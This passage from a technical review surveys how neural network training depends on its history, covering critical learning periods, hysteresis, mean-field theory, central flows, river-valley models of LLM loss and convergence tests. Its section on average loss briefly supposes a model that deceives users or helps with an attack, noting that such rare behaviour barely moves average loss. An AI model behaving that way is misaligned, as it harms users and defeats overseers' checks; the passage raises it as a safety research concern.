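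With one weight per pathway, both grow at the same speed, and training ends with A contributing 0.545 and B 0.455. With two weights per pathway, each weight grows in proportion to its size, so A's weights stay ten times as large as B's and the contributions end at 0.99 and 0.01. With three, B's final contribution is about one millionth. The error reaches zero in every case, so the gradient vanishes and B stops growing. The loss is the same for any split between the pathways, and the head start determines which split the network reaches.

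*Critical Learning Periods Emerge Even in Deep Linear Networks* (2023) analyses this kind of competition and also finds that early deficits do more harm in deeper networks. *Critical Learning Periods for Multisensory Integration in Deep Networks* (2022) describes a related experiment in which an image classifier had two sensors, one of them blurred at the start of training. After the blur ended, both sensors carried useful and partly different information, but the network still did not use the formerly blurred sensor after 180 more epochs.

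The history of training could also have a lasting effect because a model can settle into only one of several stable solutions. Hebbar and Hubinger describe a model in one of two valleys. The effect of a small push fades as training continues, but a push that carries the model over the ridge has a permanent effect. Saphra's colleagues found something similar when they trained text classifiers repeatedly with different seeds. The models fell into clusters that generalised differently, and low-loss paths connected the models within each cluster. To check whether the worse cluster simply held slower runs, they examined checkpoints from the middle of training. Models near the centre of a cluster became more firmly connected to it over time, although Saphra reports that some others did move to the better cluster.

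Training may stop before a better solution has replaced a worse one. If a high loss barrier separates the two, the solution a network reaches could depend on its history after any practical amount of training, even if an infinitely long run would erase the effect of the starting point.

### Bad data first, then good data

Kittens and children can suffer permanent damage to their sight if an eye receives poor images early in life. Achille, Rovere and Soatto (2017), in *Critical Learning Periods in Deep Networks*, tested for a similar effect in a classifier trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. For the first part of training, they blurred every photograph by shrinking it from 32 × 32 pixels to 8 × 8 and enlarging it again. They then trained for 160 more epochs on sharp photographs, the same number as in the control run. If the blur lasted beyond the first 40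 to 60 epochs, the network never caught up with the control, and its final error was up to three times as high.

The harm also depended on the timing and type of deficit. Blurring the photographs for 40 epochs did the most harm around epoch 30, when the network was learning fastest, and little or none much later. Turning the photographs upside down or scrambling the labels caused no lasting harm, and replacing the photographs with random noise did less harm than blurring them. Achille and colleagues suggest that blurring trains the network for images without fine detail, whereas noise contains no information about images.

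They also measured how strongly the output depended on each layer. After a long period of blurred images, it depended mostly on the highest layers, and the middle layers, which normally handle finer structure, stayed underdeveloped. The harm increased smoothly with the length of the blur. They point out that a single bad valley does not explain this smooth increase well, because a network would either fall into the valley or escape it.

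The learning rate, which acts as a temperature, complicates the result. It fell by 3% per epoch, so it was below 5% of its initial value when the sharp photographs were introduced after 100 blurred epochs. Achille and colleagues also found a critical period at a constant learning rate, but that rate was 0.001, compared with 0.05 at the start of their usual schedule. Pawlak (2025), in *On the Occurence of Critical Learning Periods in Neural Networks*, repeated the experiment with a ResNet-18 and raised the learning rate back to its initial value when the blur ended, which almost closed the gap. Networks generally recovered better when the learning rate was restarted at a higher value.

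A network's training history can lower its accuracy on new data even when none of the early data are bad. In *On Warm-Starting Neural Network Training*, Ash and Adams (2019) warm-started networks by training them to convergence on half of CIFAR-10 and then continuing on the whole set. They compared these with networks trained on the whole set from the beginning. Both kinds fitted the training images equally well, but the warm-started networks did worse on new images. A ResNet-18 trained with SGD scored 51.7% with a warm start and 56.2% without one, and with Adam the scores were 74.4% and 78.0%. A few epochs on the half set were enough to lower accuracy somewhat. Logistic regression, whose loss is convex, showed no significant difference.

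Some combinations of learning rate and batch size let warm-started networks match the fresh ones. But those networks took about as long to train as fresh ones, and they recovered by losing what they had learned in the first phase, since their final weights had little correlation with the weights they started from. Ash and Adams found a faster remedy, which was to shrink every weight towards zero and add a little random noise before the second phase. Pawlak ran a version that began with only 1,000 images and closed the gap entirely by resetting the learning rate.

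These results are compatible with a thermal picture. The structure of glass depends on how fast it cooled, and melting removes that effect. Similarly, much of the apparently permanent damage in these networks disappears once training is hot enough. But some damage remained when Pawlak corrupted the images of only some classes. The networks kept confusing those classes with others even when overall accuracy was high, and changing the learning rate helped less.

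Larger changes in the training data can also have lasting effects. Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Laws for Transfer*, trained language models on English text and then on Python code, and compared them with models trained only on Python. Starting with English helped when Python was scarce. For a model with 40 million weights and 300,000 characters of Python, it helped as much as adding roughly a thousand times that amount of Python. But when Python was plentiful, small models that had started with English did worse than those trained only on Python, and they didn't catch up even with 10 or 100 times the amount of data at which performance normally levels off.

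Hernandez and colleagues called this ossification. They had done little tuning for the second phase, and they acknowledged that better settings might fix the problem and that large models might behave differently. *Uncovering Neural Scaling Laws in Molecular Representation Learning* (2023) found a similar crossover at about 40,000 training examples in networks that predict the properties of molecules. According to *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (2025), a language model can also become harder to adapt the longer its first phase of training lasts.

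The effect of training history can still be predictable. When there was little Python data to train on, the benefit of pretraining on English followed a power law in model size and the amount of Python data. Such a formula has to include what the model was trained on first, but not the path its weights took.

### Similar accuracy, different internals

Two training orders can produce the same accuracy but different internal representations. Mutlu (2026), in *Behavioral Convergence Without Representational Convergence*, trained 20 pairs of small networks to read handwritten digits. The two networks in each pair started from identical weights. One learned the digits 0 to 4 and then 5 to 9, and the other learned 5 to 9 first. Both then trained on all ten digits, with the same batches in the same order and the optimiser's running averages reset.

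In 16 of the pairs, both networks reached at least 97% accuracy, and their accuracies were within 0.2 percentage points of each other. They still disagreed on about 3% of the test images. Mutlu also compared their internal activations on a scale where 0 means perfect agreement, and the average difference was 0.139. In a separate set of five pairs, the difference was 0.153 after 10,000 shared updates and 0.190 after 50,000, so longer training did not reduce it. However, new classifiers trained on the two networks' activations, with 500 labelled examples per class, had practically the same accuracy.

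The experiment shows that an early difference can persist, but not that task order is unusual in this respect. *The Butterfly Effect* (2025) reports that training is highly sensitive to small changes in the initial weights, so other early disturbances might have similarly lasting effects. Mutlu did find a hint that inactive units help preserve the difference. In the standard design, a unit that is switched off for a given input receives no gradient from it. A variant that always lets a little gradient through reduced the difference in all five pairs tested, from 0.155 to 0.115 on average, though five pairs are too few to be conclusive.

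Language models also retain traces of the order of their training data. In *Fresh in memory*, Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025) trained Llama-3.2-1B, a small model from Meta, on six sets of facts in turn. The facts were about 16,000 famous people, whose names they replaced with random strings so that the model could not draw on earlier knowledge. A linear classifier given only the model's activations could tell whether a person it had not seen before came from the first set or the last, with over 90% accuracy.

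The researchers then trained the model for 30 more epochs on all six sets mixed together. The classifier's accuracy fell to about 63%, compared with 50% for guessing, and most of the fall came in the first few epochs. When they mixed the sets from the start, accuracy was 50%, so the signal came from the order of training. Krasheninnikov and colleagues suggest that the signal persists because nothing in gradient descent pushes the model to remove a distinction that does not affect the objective. If so, the loss does not determine that property, and predicting it requires knowing the training history.

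Changing the initial weights can have a similar effect. In grokking, a network first memorises its training examples and only much later, often suddenly, begins to generalise. In *Grokking vs. Learning*, Manning-Coe, Gliozzi and colleagues (2025) produced either grokking or steady learning with the same data and architecture by multiplying all the initial weights by a constant. Their tasks were addition modulo 113, in which sums wrap around like hours on a clock, and telling whether a simulated magnet was ordered or disordered.

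Grokking and steady learning led to the same features. In the magnet task, neurons in the final layer tracked the magnet's energy. In the addition task, each neuron responded mainly to waves of a single frequency. A neuron that uses the sine and cosine of one frequency should score about 0.5 on a measure of this concentration. The average score was 0.43 after grokking and 0.53 after steady learning.

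The networks differed in how many of their weights they needed. Manning-Coe and colleagues deleted the smallest weights and measured the accuracy that remained. In the addition task, steadily trained networks with small initial weights tolerated more deletion than grokked ones. The most compressible network lost only 5% of its accuracy when 95% of its weights were deleted, which by their measure made it 25 times as compressible as the original. It was trained with ten times the usual weight decay, so its initial weights alone do not explain the result. The advantage of steady learning disappeared when the batch size rose from 64 to 200, and it never appeared in the magnet task. In these two tasks, the features could be predicted without knowing the route that training took, but how the network encoded them sometimes depended on that route.

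### Why early differences may not last

Grokking supports one reply to the historical view. The network first memorises, then a different solution takes over, and its features end up the same as those of a network that never went through a long period of memorising. Hebbar and Hubinger allow for this in their own account, where a model may seem settled on one of two alternatives until a more powerful circuit forms and replaces both. A safety check made before that point would be of little use.

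Another reply is that networks may not need to cross the ridges. Mutlu cites earlier work which found that low-loss paths often connect minima that look separate. A network could move along such a path without an unlikely climb, but training will not necessarily follow it. Where the loss is flat, only noise moves the weights, and that noise can die out once a network fits every example. Mutlu's own pairs remained different after tens of thousands of identical updates.

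Many networks also seem to develop in the same order. An induction head is a circuit that finds an earlier occurrence of the current word and predicts that the same word will follow it again. In a comment on Hebbar and Hubinger's post, the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda counted these circuits as evidence against path dependence, because they appear suddenly and at about the same point in training across a range of model sizes and architectures. He added that the timing seemed very sensitive to how a model represents word positions. *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training* (2025) likewise found that most of the features it tracked begin to form around one point in training, and that more complex ones form later.

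Elgaar and Amiri (2026), in *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining*, tested whether data order can change this sequence. They trained language models with 14 million to 1 billion weights on 300 billion tokens (word fragments). Every run used the same text samples, either shuffled or sorted by a linguistic score such as word frequency. They fitted a single statistical model of training phases to measurements of the weights. The models went through the same phases under every ordering, but the time they spent in each phase differed between orderings.

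The order of the training data still had some effect. Shuffled data gave noisier gradients in the smallest models, but the difference was smaller at 410 million weights. Sorting samples by the variety of their verbs improved accuracy in a small model, and reversing that order removed much of the gain. Sorting also changed which sources came last, so part of the effect may reflect the kind of text a model saw most recently rather than a lasting influence of its early development.

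### Hysteresis as a test

Physicists test for dependence on history by changing a setting, changing it back and checking whether the system returns to its earlier state. A piece of iron stays partly magnetised after an external magnetic field is removed, so the present field alone does not determine its state. This effect, called hysteresis, cannot occur in equilibrium, where the current settings fix the probability of every state. However, a system that shows hysteresis after one waiting time may still reach equilibrium after a longer one. Water can stay liquid for a long time below its freezing point, although ice is the equilibrium state.

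A clean test would let a network settle at one setting, move it to another, bring it back, and compare it with a network that had spent the same number of steps at the original setting. *Learning by training* (2025) describes a physical version, in which a computer adjusts the diameters of simulated spheres until the packing has a chosen mechanical property. The researchers repeatedly raise and lower the target and measure how far the diameters are from their earlier values each time it returns. A distance of zero would mean training is fully reversible. They found distances above zero and traced them partly to the learning rate and not to incomplete convergence.

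Researchers have used the term for neural networks since at least 2015. *Scalable Gradient-Based Tuning of Continuous Regularization Hyperparameters* (2015) compared networks whose regularisation settings had changed during training with networks trained at the final settings throughout. On CIFAR-10, retraining at the final settings gave significantly better results. A commenter on Hebbar and Hubinger's post described a simpler case, in which a small network learns a boundary between two groups of points. Training for about 100 steps with a penalty on large weights and then removing it gave a different boundary from training without the penalty. The difference lasted for at least 5,000 more steps.

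Pollanen (2026), in *The Viscosity of Logic*, looked for hysteresis in the language model Mistral-7B. The training method, direct preference optimisation, teaches a model to favour the better of two answers, and a setting, β, controls how strongly. Some runs trained for 200 steps at β = 0.01, and others trained for 200 steps at 0.02 and then 200 at 0.01. The models were then scored on logic questions, where a positive score means that the model prefers the correct answer. Over five seeds, the runs trained only at 0.01 averaged +0.29, and those trained first at 0.02 averaged −0.12.

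This is suggestive, but the score is based on only three questions, and the detour took twice as many steps. Without runs of 400 steps at β = 0.01 for comparison, the extra training could explain some or all of the difference. The runs were also short, so both routes may have ended before the network settled.

At least one test found no hysteresis. *Unsupervised neural-implicit laser absorption tomography for quantitative imaging of unsteady flames* (2025) uses neural networks to reconstruct a flame from laser measurements. A setting controls how strongly training is regularised. The researchers started groups of ten networks with this setting 100 times too low or 100 times too high, then corrected it halfway through. The networks quickly joined the path followed by networks trained with the correct value from the start, and moved towards the same end point.

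## The view that training obeys large-scale laws without reaching equilibrium

Water flowing through a pipe is not in equilibrium, because pressure keeps pushing it forward while friction slows it down. Engineers can still predict the flow from the density, pressure and velocity at each point, without tracking molecules. Some researchers hope to predict neural networks in the same way, by finding large-scale variables that follow their own laws during training, whether or not training ever reaches equilibrium.

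Such variables must form a closed set, meaning that their present values determine how they will change. This is hard to achieve. Suppose a quantity x falls at a rate of x² in each of many training runs. The average of x across runs then falls at a rate equal to the average of x², which depends on how widely the runs are spread. The change in that spread depends on the average of x³, and so on without end. The average of x is therefore not a closed set by itself unless something else fixes the spread.

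Collisions make it possible to describe a fluid by its large-scale quantities alone. A molecule of air collides billions of times a second, so the velocities in any small region settle almost at once into the equilibrium distribution for the local temperature. Only the differences between regions remain, and a few equations describe how they change. The fluid is in local equilibrium everywhere, although as a whole it may be far from equilibrium. Researchers have found several ways to describe a neural network by large-scale quantities alone, and only some of them resemble this one.

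### What learning mechanics tries to predict

Simon and colleagues want learning mechanics, their name for such a theory, to predict statistics of a network's training process, hidden representations, final weights and performance. They prefer accurate average-case predictions to worst-case guarantees. They see the main obstacle as complexity rather than missing information, since researchers know the exact rule that updates the weights and can record every weight and gradient.

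Simon and colleagues study the process of training as well as its end point, because the end point depends on the process. The learning rate and batch size affect the path training takes through weight space, which in turn affects how well the network generalises and how far it can be compressed. They also think researchers will need to look closely at how training selects functions to find out why it favours those that generalise.

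Researchers in learning mechanics often seek less than a full solution. Engineers can't solve for the turbulent flow in a pipe, but they can predict whether flow will be smooth or turbulent from the Reynolds number, which they calculate from the pipe's diameter and the fluid's speed, density and viscosity. Simon and colleagues see a similar role for theories of training settings. In a standard network, the best learning rate falls as the layers get wider, so a value tuned on a narrow network is wrong for a wide one. Theorists worked out how to scale the settings with width so that a network of any width keeps learning new features at a stable rate. The best learning rate then stays nearly constant, so engineers can tune it on a narrow network, which takes less compute, and use the result on a wide one. The theory covers only the limit of infinite width and does not fully explain why the method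 works so well at practical widths.

Simon and colleagues do not expect learning mechanics to describe everything. They compare a complete description to a map as large as the world, and expect the theory to fail for many small or specially constructed networks. The theory also explains little about meaning. For example, no one can write down a formula that separates pictures of cats from pictures of dogs, and the theory does not provide one.

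### One representative neuron in place of a wide layer

In a network with N neurons per layer, the input to each neuron is a weighted sum over the neurons in the previous layer. As N grows, each neuron contributes less to the sum. In the limit of infinite width, the sum depends only on averages over the layer, which are the same for almost every random choice of initial weights. Dynamical mean-field theory (DMFT) uses this to replace a layer with one representative neuron.

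*Self-Consistent Dynamical Field Theory of Kernel Evolution in Wide Neural Networks* (2022) develops the method for networks that learn new features. It follows two kinds of average, called kernels:

Φ(μ, t; α, s) = average over neurons of (activation on example μ at time t) × (activation on example α at time s)

G(μ, t; α, s) = the same average for the gradient signals that training sends back through the network

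Φ measures how similarly a layer represents two examples, possibly at different stages of training. The theory also needs response functions, which measure how much a small push on a neuron changes that neuron later in training.

Each neuron's activity is an independent draw from a probability distribution that the kernels and response functions determine. Averaging over that distribution must give back the same kernels. Researchers can therefore start with a guess, simulate many draws of a neuron's activity, recalculate the kernels and repeat until they stop changing. The calculation requires the data, the loss and the architecture, but not the weights of any actual network.

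A weight at time t equals its initial value plus all the updates since, and each update depends on the activations and gradients when it was made. When theorists eliminate the weights from the equations, those earlier activations and gradients remain, so the equations have memory. Huang and Deng describe the result as a single neuron with memory, driven by noise correlated over time.

The method is easier to see in a small model. *Precise Dynamics of Diagonal Linear Networks* (2025) applies it to networks in which each input has its own separate pathway to the output. If w(t) is the strength of a pathway and w* its correct value, the main variable is

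C(t, t′) = average of (w(t) − w*) × (w(t′) − w*)

When its two times are equal, C is the average squared error of the pathways. C, a response function, and a similar pair of functions for the prediction errors reduce thousands of coupled equations to an equation for one random quantity. In the limit of a very large model, the solution gives the training and test error at every moment.

Such a calculation would be much simpler in equilibrium. A correlation would depend only on the time between two measurements, and the fluctuation-dissipation theorem would give the response from the correlation and the temperature. *Disordered Dynamics in High Dimensions* (2026) derives the equations for a deep model in which neither simplification is available. Correlation and response depend on when each measurement takes place, and one has to solve for both together. The equations still form a closed set,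 which shows that a predictive theory does not require equilibrium.

The size of DMFT's kernels limits its practical use. They have an entry for every pair of examples at every pair of times, so 1,000 examples and 1,000 steps already give 10¹² entries per layer. The 2022 theory also keeps the number of examples and the training time fixed as the width goes to infinity, whereas engineers normally use far more examples than a layer has neurons. Simon and colleagues point out that a network with unlimited weights and a fixed dataset can fit the data perfectly, so this limit can't explain how performance improves with model size. Other versions of the theory let data and model size grow together.

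Using any such limit means assuming that real networks behave like approximations to infinite ones, much as a weather forecast computed on a grid approximates the continuous atmosphere. Simon and colleagues call this the Discretization Hypothesis and admit that no one has made it precise or proved it. They say it would be false if finite size brought a general benefit that nothing else could provide.

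### Averaging out the oscillations of gradient descent

Whereas DMFT removes individual neurons from the description, a central flow keeps all the weights and removes their fast oscillations. Cohen, Damian and colleagues (2024) developed the method in *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows* for gradient descent on the full dataset, where there is no batch noise.

Gradient descent can oscillate even without noise. In a direction with curvature S, each step multiplies the displacement x from the minimum by 1 − ηS, where η is the learning rate. If S is greater than 2/η, x changes sign at every step and grows, so training on a quadratic loss would diverge. At a learning rate of 0.01, the threshold is 200. A curvature of 210 multiplies x by −1.1 at each step, so after 50 steps x is about 117 times as large.

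Neural networks usually avoid this. Cohen and colleagues trained an image classifier at that learning rate, and the sharpness of its loss (the largest curvature in any direction) reached 200 after about 2,900 steps. The weights began to oscillate and the loss rose. Then the sharpness fell below 200 and the oscillations shrank. This cycle repeated, and the sharpness stayed near 200 while the loss fell over the long run. Researchers call this regime the edge of stability.

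The explanation lies in how the curvature itself varies. Let w be the average position and u the direction of oscillation. The gradient at w + xu is approximately

∇L(w) + xSu + ½x²∇S(w)

The middle term pushes the weights back and forth, and it averages to zero because x is positive as often as negative. But x² is always positive, so the last term does not cancel. It pushes the weights towards lower sharpness, and the push grows with the oscillation. Averaging over time gives the central flow:

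dw/dt = −η [∇L(w) + ½σ²∇S(w)]

Here σ² is the average of x². The equation is not yet closed, because nothing in it determines σ². Cohen and colleagues closed it with the observation that sharpness stays at 2/η. Only one value of σ² exactly cancels the tendency of sharpness to rise:

σ² = 2 × (∇S · −∇L) / ‖∇S‖²

When several directions oscillate at once, a covariance matrix replaces σ². The individual oscillations are then often chaotic, but the flow still predicts their size. It also predicts that each oscillating direction adds σ²/η to the average loss, on top of a smooth underlying loss that never increases.

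The central flow shows that the learning rate sets the speed of training and also limits the sharpness of the regions that training can pass through. A higher learning rate therefore changes the path of training as well as its speed. In terms of effective objectives, training minimises the loss plus a curvature penalty that is just strong enough to keep sharpness within that limit.

Cohen and colleagues compared the flow with real training on six architectures, including a transformer, using a small set of photographs and an artificial sorting task. The flow generally stayed close to the actual weights, while an equation without the curvature penalty drifted away. The flow was less accurate at high learning rates, in networks whose activation functions have sharp corners, and with cross-entropy loss, which most language models use. Its derivation is informal. *The Multiple Timescales of Gradient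 Descent on the Edge of Stability* (2026) derives the flow more systematically by separating fast and slow motion, assuming that the valleys are steep. *Unifying Central Flow, Rod Flow, and the Edge Coupling* (2026) extends it to momentum and to Adam, the optimiser behind many language models. No version yet covers training on random batches (SGD), and Cohen and colleagues are not sure that SGD oscillates around a smooth path.

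This is strong evidence that the fine details of the oscillations don't matter. But a central flow doesn't by itself predict the trained network from the objective, because computing it requires knowing the starting weights and following every weight through training, which takes more computation than training the network. It could help with such prediction indirectly, because it gives an explicit formula for the learning rate's effect that a theory with fewer variables could use.

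### Settled valleys and a drifting river in language models

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Thermodynamic Laws for Large Language Model Training*, use noise where Cohen and colleagues use oscillations, and their description comes closest to local equilibrium in a fluid. They start from evidence that the loss of a language model resembles a river at the bottom of a steep valley. The weights bounce quickly between the valley walls while drifting slowly downstream. In two dimensions, the loss is

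loss = c(y) + ½a(y)x²

where y is the position along the river, x is the distance from its middle, c is the height of the riverbed and a is the steepness of the walls.

Under SGD, x settles after roughly 1/(aη) steps. At a learning rate of 0.1, this takes 5 steps if a is 2, but a million steps if a is 0.00001. The same training run can therefore be long enough for steep directions to reach equilibrium but far too short for shallow ones. Once x has settled, its random motion adds T/2 to the average loss, where T = ησ²/2 and σ² is now the variance of the gradient noise. This amount is the same however steep the direction is, a result physicists call the equipartition theorem.

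This gives two testable predictions. The part of the loss that comes from bouncing should be proportional to the learning rate, and lowering the rate should remove the same amount of loss however far downstream the model has drifted. Liu and colleagues tested the proportionality on GPT-2 small, a language model with 124 million weights. They trained it for 9,000 steps, keeping the learning rate at 0.0006 after a warm-up, and then lowered the rate to various final values over another 1,000 steps. Except at the lowest final rates, the loss followed

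loss = 3.145 + 110 × final learning rate

By this formula, halving the final rate from 0.0006 to 0.0003 lowers the loss by 0.033. Liu and colleagues fitted both numbers to the results, so the evidence for the theory is that the relationship is linear, not that the slope is 110. From the slope, they estimated that about 5 million directions, 4% of the total, behave like steep valley walls. The estimate assumes a simplified optimiser without momentum, but they trained the model with Adam.

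The linear relationship did not hold at the lowest final learning rates. Loss was lowest at a final rate of about 0.00005 and rose below that. In the theory, this happens because the system cools too fast. The learning rate sets both the temperature and how far the weights move per step, so at a very low rate the weights get stuck high on the valley walls before they can settle.

Liu and colleagues derived the fastest way to cool a single direction. After a step at rate η, the variance of x is

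new variance = (1 − ηa)² × old variance + η²σ²

Choosing the η that minimises this at every step makes 1/variance grow by a²/σ² each time, so the variance eventually falls as one over the number of steps. The corresponding learning rate is

η(t) = (η₀/2) / (1 + t/h), with h = 2/(aη₀)

The learning rate should drop immediately from its original value η₀ to η₀/2, halve again after h steps, and then fall more and more slowly. For 10,000 identical directions with a steepness of 2 and a starting rate of 0.1, the formula gives h = 10. In a simulation of this case, the best schedule in a grid of alternatives had the predicted values. In a real network the steepness varies, so no single h suits every direction. But the calculation still explains why lowering the rate to zero can be wasteful, since the ideal schedule never reaches zero.

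The settled directions also affect the drift. Bouncing costs more where the valley is narrow, so it pushes the weights towards wider stretches. On average, y moves down the slope of

c(y) + (T/2) × log a(y)

which is the free energy of the valley at that point, apart from a constant. Like the oscillations in a central flow, the noise produces a curvature penalty. If the valley narrows downstream, this penalty can slow progress or even stop it.

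To look for such an effect, Liu and colleagues trained GPT-2 at three learning rates, ending every run at the same rate. Without the extra push, progress along the valley should depend only on the sum of the learning rates over all steps, so 1,000 steps at one rate should equal 500 steps at double that rate. The three loss curves roughly coincided when plotted against this sum. Lower rates gave slightly lower losses, which suggests that the valley narrows slightly.

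In these runs, the sum of the learning rates and the final learning rate were nearly enough to predict the loss of a network with 124 million weights. But the runs were short, and Liu and colleagues warn that the extra push could matter more later in training, when the valleys may be steeper. They also treat the river as straight and ignore weight decay.

### Loss curves that coincide

Scaling laws are the best-known regularity of this kind. Within a family of similar networks, the test loss falls as a power law in the number of weights, the amount of data and the amount of computation. Engineers use these laws to predict the loss of a large model from the losses of smaller ones. The laws began as empirical fits, and Simon and colleagues say that no theory can yet reliably predict the exponents for realistic networks and data. Scientists likewise used Boyle's law for gases long before they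 could explain it with molecules.

A scaling law does not require training to finish. In compute-optimal training, engineers choose the model size and the amount of data that together give the lowest loss for a fixed amount of computation. A common form for the excess loss, above the minimum that any model could reach, is

excess loss = A/N^α + B/D^β

for N weights and D units of data. If the cost is proportional to N × D, the best choice makes the first term β/α times the second. Suppose both exponents are 0.5, so that the two terms are equal. Training the same model on four times as much data would halve the second term and lower the excess loss by another 25%. A compute-optimal run therefore stops while the loss is still falling, because a larger model would be a better use of the extra computation.

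*Scaling Collapse Reveals Universal Dynamics in Compute-Optimally Trained Neural Networks* (2025) reports that loss follows a regular pattern throughout training, as well as at the end. The paper rescales the loss curves of models of different sizes so that both compute and loss equal 1 at the end of training. The rescaled curves coincide. This effect appeared across several datasets, learning-rate schedules and architectures, including transformers trained to predict the next token.

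Power laws explain much of this. After a fraction f of a compute-optimal run, the formula above gives

excess loss / final excess loss = (β/α + f^(−β)) / (β/α + 1)

The formula no longer contains the number of weights, so if both exponents are 0.5, every model should have 1.5 times its final excess loss a quarter of the way through training. The formula leaves out the effect of changing the learning rate, which the researchers predicted separately with a simple model of SGD noise.

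When the learning rate fell during training, the rescaled loss curves of different models matched more closely than the raw loss curves of a single model trained with different random seeds. This is possible because rescaling removes some of the differences between runs. For example, a run whose excess loss is 1% too high throughout has exactly the same rescaled curve as an average run. Scaling the training settings badly broke the match, so engineers could use a mismatch early in a large run as a warning. The match is a useful prediction about a system that never reaches equilibrium, but it concerns only the loss.

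### What this view shares with the other two

Researchers who study large-scale laws can accept part of the equilibrium view. In the river model, the steep directions settle into a Gibbs distribution, the temperature has its usual meaning, and the slow drift follows a free energy. These researchers object to extending this description to all of weight space, including shallow directions that would need millions of steps to settle. Simon and colleagues also treat it as an open question whether training tends to find the simplest function with a low loss. If it does, a rule much like the one the equilibrium view proposes may rank finished solutions, but the dynamics of training would justify that rule.

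Simon and colleagues agree with the historical view that a network's starting point and its route through training can matter. For example, multiplying a network's initial output by a constant can determine whether it learns new features or barely changes its hidden representations. They also adopt Saphra's comparison with evolution, and hope a theory of training will explain the mechanisms inside finished networks. But they expect a summary of the history to be enough for prediction. In DMFT, the memory consists of averages over neurons, and in the GPT-2 experiments the sum of the learning rates could replace almost the entire schedule.

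The amount of history such a summary must contain depends on the experiment. The sum of the learning rates does not depend on whether the early photographs were blurred, so it could not have been used to predict the lasting damage that Achille and colleagues found. A theory for that case would need at least one more variable, and the list of variables may not stay short.

### Average loss and rare behaviour

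People who worry about AI safety usually want to know whether a particular model will deceive its users or help with an attack. Such behaviour may hardly affect the quantities that these theories predict. If it occurs on one word in a million and raises the loss there by 10, the average loss rises by 0.00001. By comparison, halving GPT-2's final learning rate improved its loss by 0.033.

*Quick Paper Review*, a forum post about the paper by Simon and colleagues, makes a related objection. The reviewer thinks the paper makes a better case that some theory will exist than that it will be broad or useful. The reviewer argues that learning mechanics offers no hope of understanding the algorithms in a particular network, let alone a rigorous tool for auditing one, and that most of the work explains facts that were already known. The reviewer accepts the rules for scaling training settings as an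 exception, but notes that engineers could have found them by experiment or with much simpler models.

A commenter on the post compared neural networks to materials. Almost any dilute collection of molecules behaves like a gas, whatever the details of their interactions, but the stress at which a piece of metal breaks can depend on the flaws in that piece. Statistical physics is useful partly because it can separate these two kinds of property. The commenter thought neural networks would show a spectrum between them, and that theorists should pay more attention to the structure of data.

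Simon and colleagues anticipated part of the objection. In their analogy, learning mechanics is like physics, studying the mechanisms inside networks is like biology, and studying a model's capabilities, personality and goals is like psychology. They expect to need all three, and they place learning mechanics furthest from psychology. Imbue's *learning mechanics*, an interview with two of the lead authors, describes the theory as "more distant from the semantics" and closer to the training process.

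Simon and colleagues expect a theory of training to help with safety indirectly. Researchers who look for mechanisms often make assumptions, for example that a concept corresponds to a direction in a network's activations, or that only a small part of the network carries out a given task. A theory of training could show when these assumptions hold and why the mechanisms form. They also argue that regulators need clear variables to describe AI systems.

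The reviewer's description of what the theory covers is largely undisputed in this reply. The disagreement is about how much the omission matters. The indirect benefits are plausible, but for now they are mostly hopes. Even a successful theory of averages might predict how many of a thousand trained models show a dangerous behaviour, but not whether the model about to be released does.

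## Whether training runs long enough to forget where it started

The equilibrium view holds only if training converges, meaning that the starting point no longer affects the result. Engineers use "converge" more loosely, to mean that the loss curve has gone flat. A third meaning lies between these two.

The Gibbs distribution applies only if the probability distribution of the weights is stationary, which is harder to check than whether the loss has flattened or the function the network computes has stopped changing. A flat loss is the easiest to see but the least informative. The function can keep changing after the loss flattens, because networks with almost the same accuracy can disagree about individual images. The function can also stop changing while the weights move, because many weight settings compute the same function. The weights can keep moving forever even when their distribution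 is stationary, as molecules do in a gas at equilibrium.

### How fast each direction settles

As in the river model of language-model training, a direction with curvature h settles in about 1/(ηh) steps at learning rate η. After t steps, a fraction of about exp(−ηht) of its starting displacement from the minimum remains. With η = 0.1 and a run of 100,000 steps, the results are:

| Curvature h | Steps to settle | Starting displacement left at the end |
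|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | practically none |
| 10⁻³ | 10,000 | 0.005% |
| 10⁻⁴ | 100,000 | 37% |
| 10⁻⁵ | 1 million | 90% |
| 10⁻⁷ | 100 million | 99.9% |

Directions with curvature far above 10⁻⁴ have settled, and those far below it have barely moved. Most directions are probably far below it. *The Limiting Dynamics of SGD* (Kunin, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues, 2021) cites several measurements of trained networks in which most curvatures are close to zero and a few are much larger.

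Longer training lowers the threshold slowly, since a run must be 100 times as long to bring it from 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻⁶. Engineers also usually reduce the learning rate during training, and another 100,000 steps at a rate of 0.001 have no more effect than 1,000 steps at 0.1.

Weight decay limits how long this takes. A decay of strength λ adds λ to the curvature in every direction, so even where the loss is flat, the influence of the starting weights fades in about 1/(ηλ) steps. This limit applies within a single bowl of the loss, and crossing a ridge into another bowl can take exponentially longer.

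An unsettled direction can be left out of a prediction if it hardly affects the network's outputs on new inputs. A flat direction hardly affects the training loss, by definition, but it may still affect those outputs, and in some networks the slow directions are the important ones.

### A test that training can fail

Yaida (2018), in *Fluctuation-dissipation relations for stochastic gradient descent*, derived a check that is much stricter than looking at the loss curve. Let g be the gradient on a random batch. One step of SGD changes the squared length of the weights θ to

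|θ − ηg|² = |θ|² − 2η θ·g + η²|g|²

If the distribution over weights is stationary, the average of |θ|² is the same before and after the step, so the last two terms must cancel on average. The batch gradient averages to the full gradient ∇L, which gives

average of θ·∇L = (η/2) × average of |g|²

The left side measures how strongly the loss pulls the weights inwards, and the right side measures how strongly the steps push them outwards. The derivation assumes only stationarity, so the result holds even if the noise is uneven and the steps are large. The ideal gas law for rescalable networks is essentially a special case in which all of the inward pull comes from weight decay.

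Measuring both sides during training takes little compute. Yaida tracked their running averages in two small image classifiers, one for handwritten digits and one for CIFAR-10. The two sides converged during the first 100 epochs at a learning rate of 0.1, and again after each later reduction, though this took longer at lower rates. Yaida then used the test to schedule the learning rate, cutting it by 10% whenever the two sides agreed to within 1%. In the long run, this gave about the same accuracy as a schedule fixed in advance.

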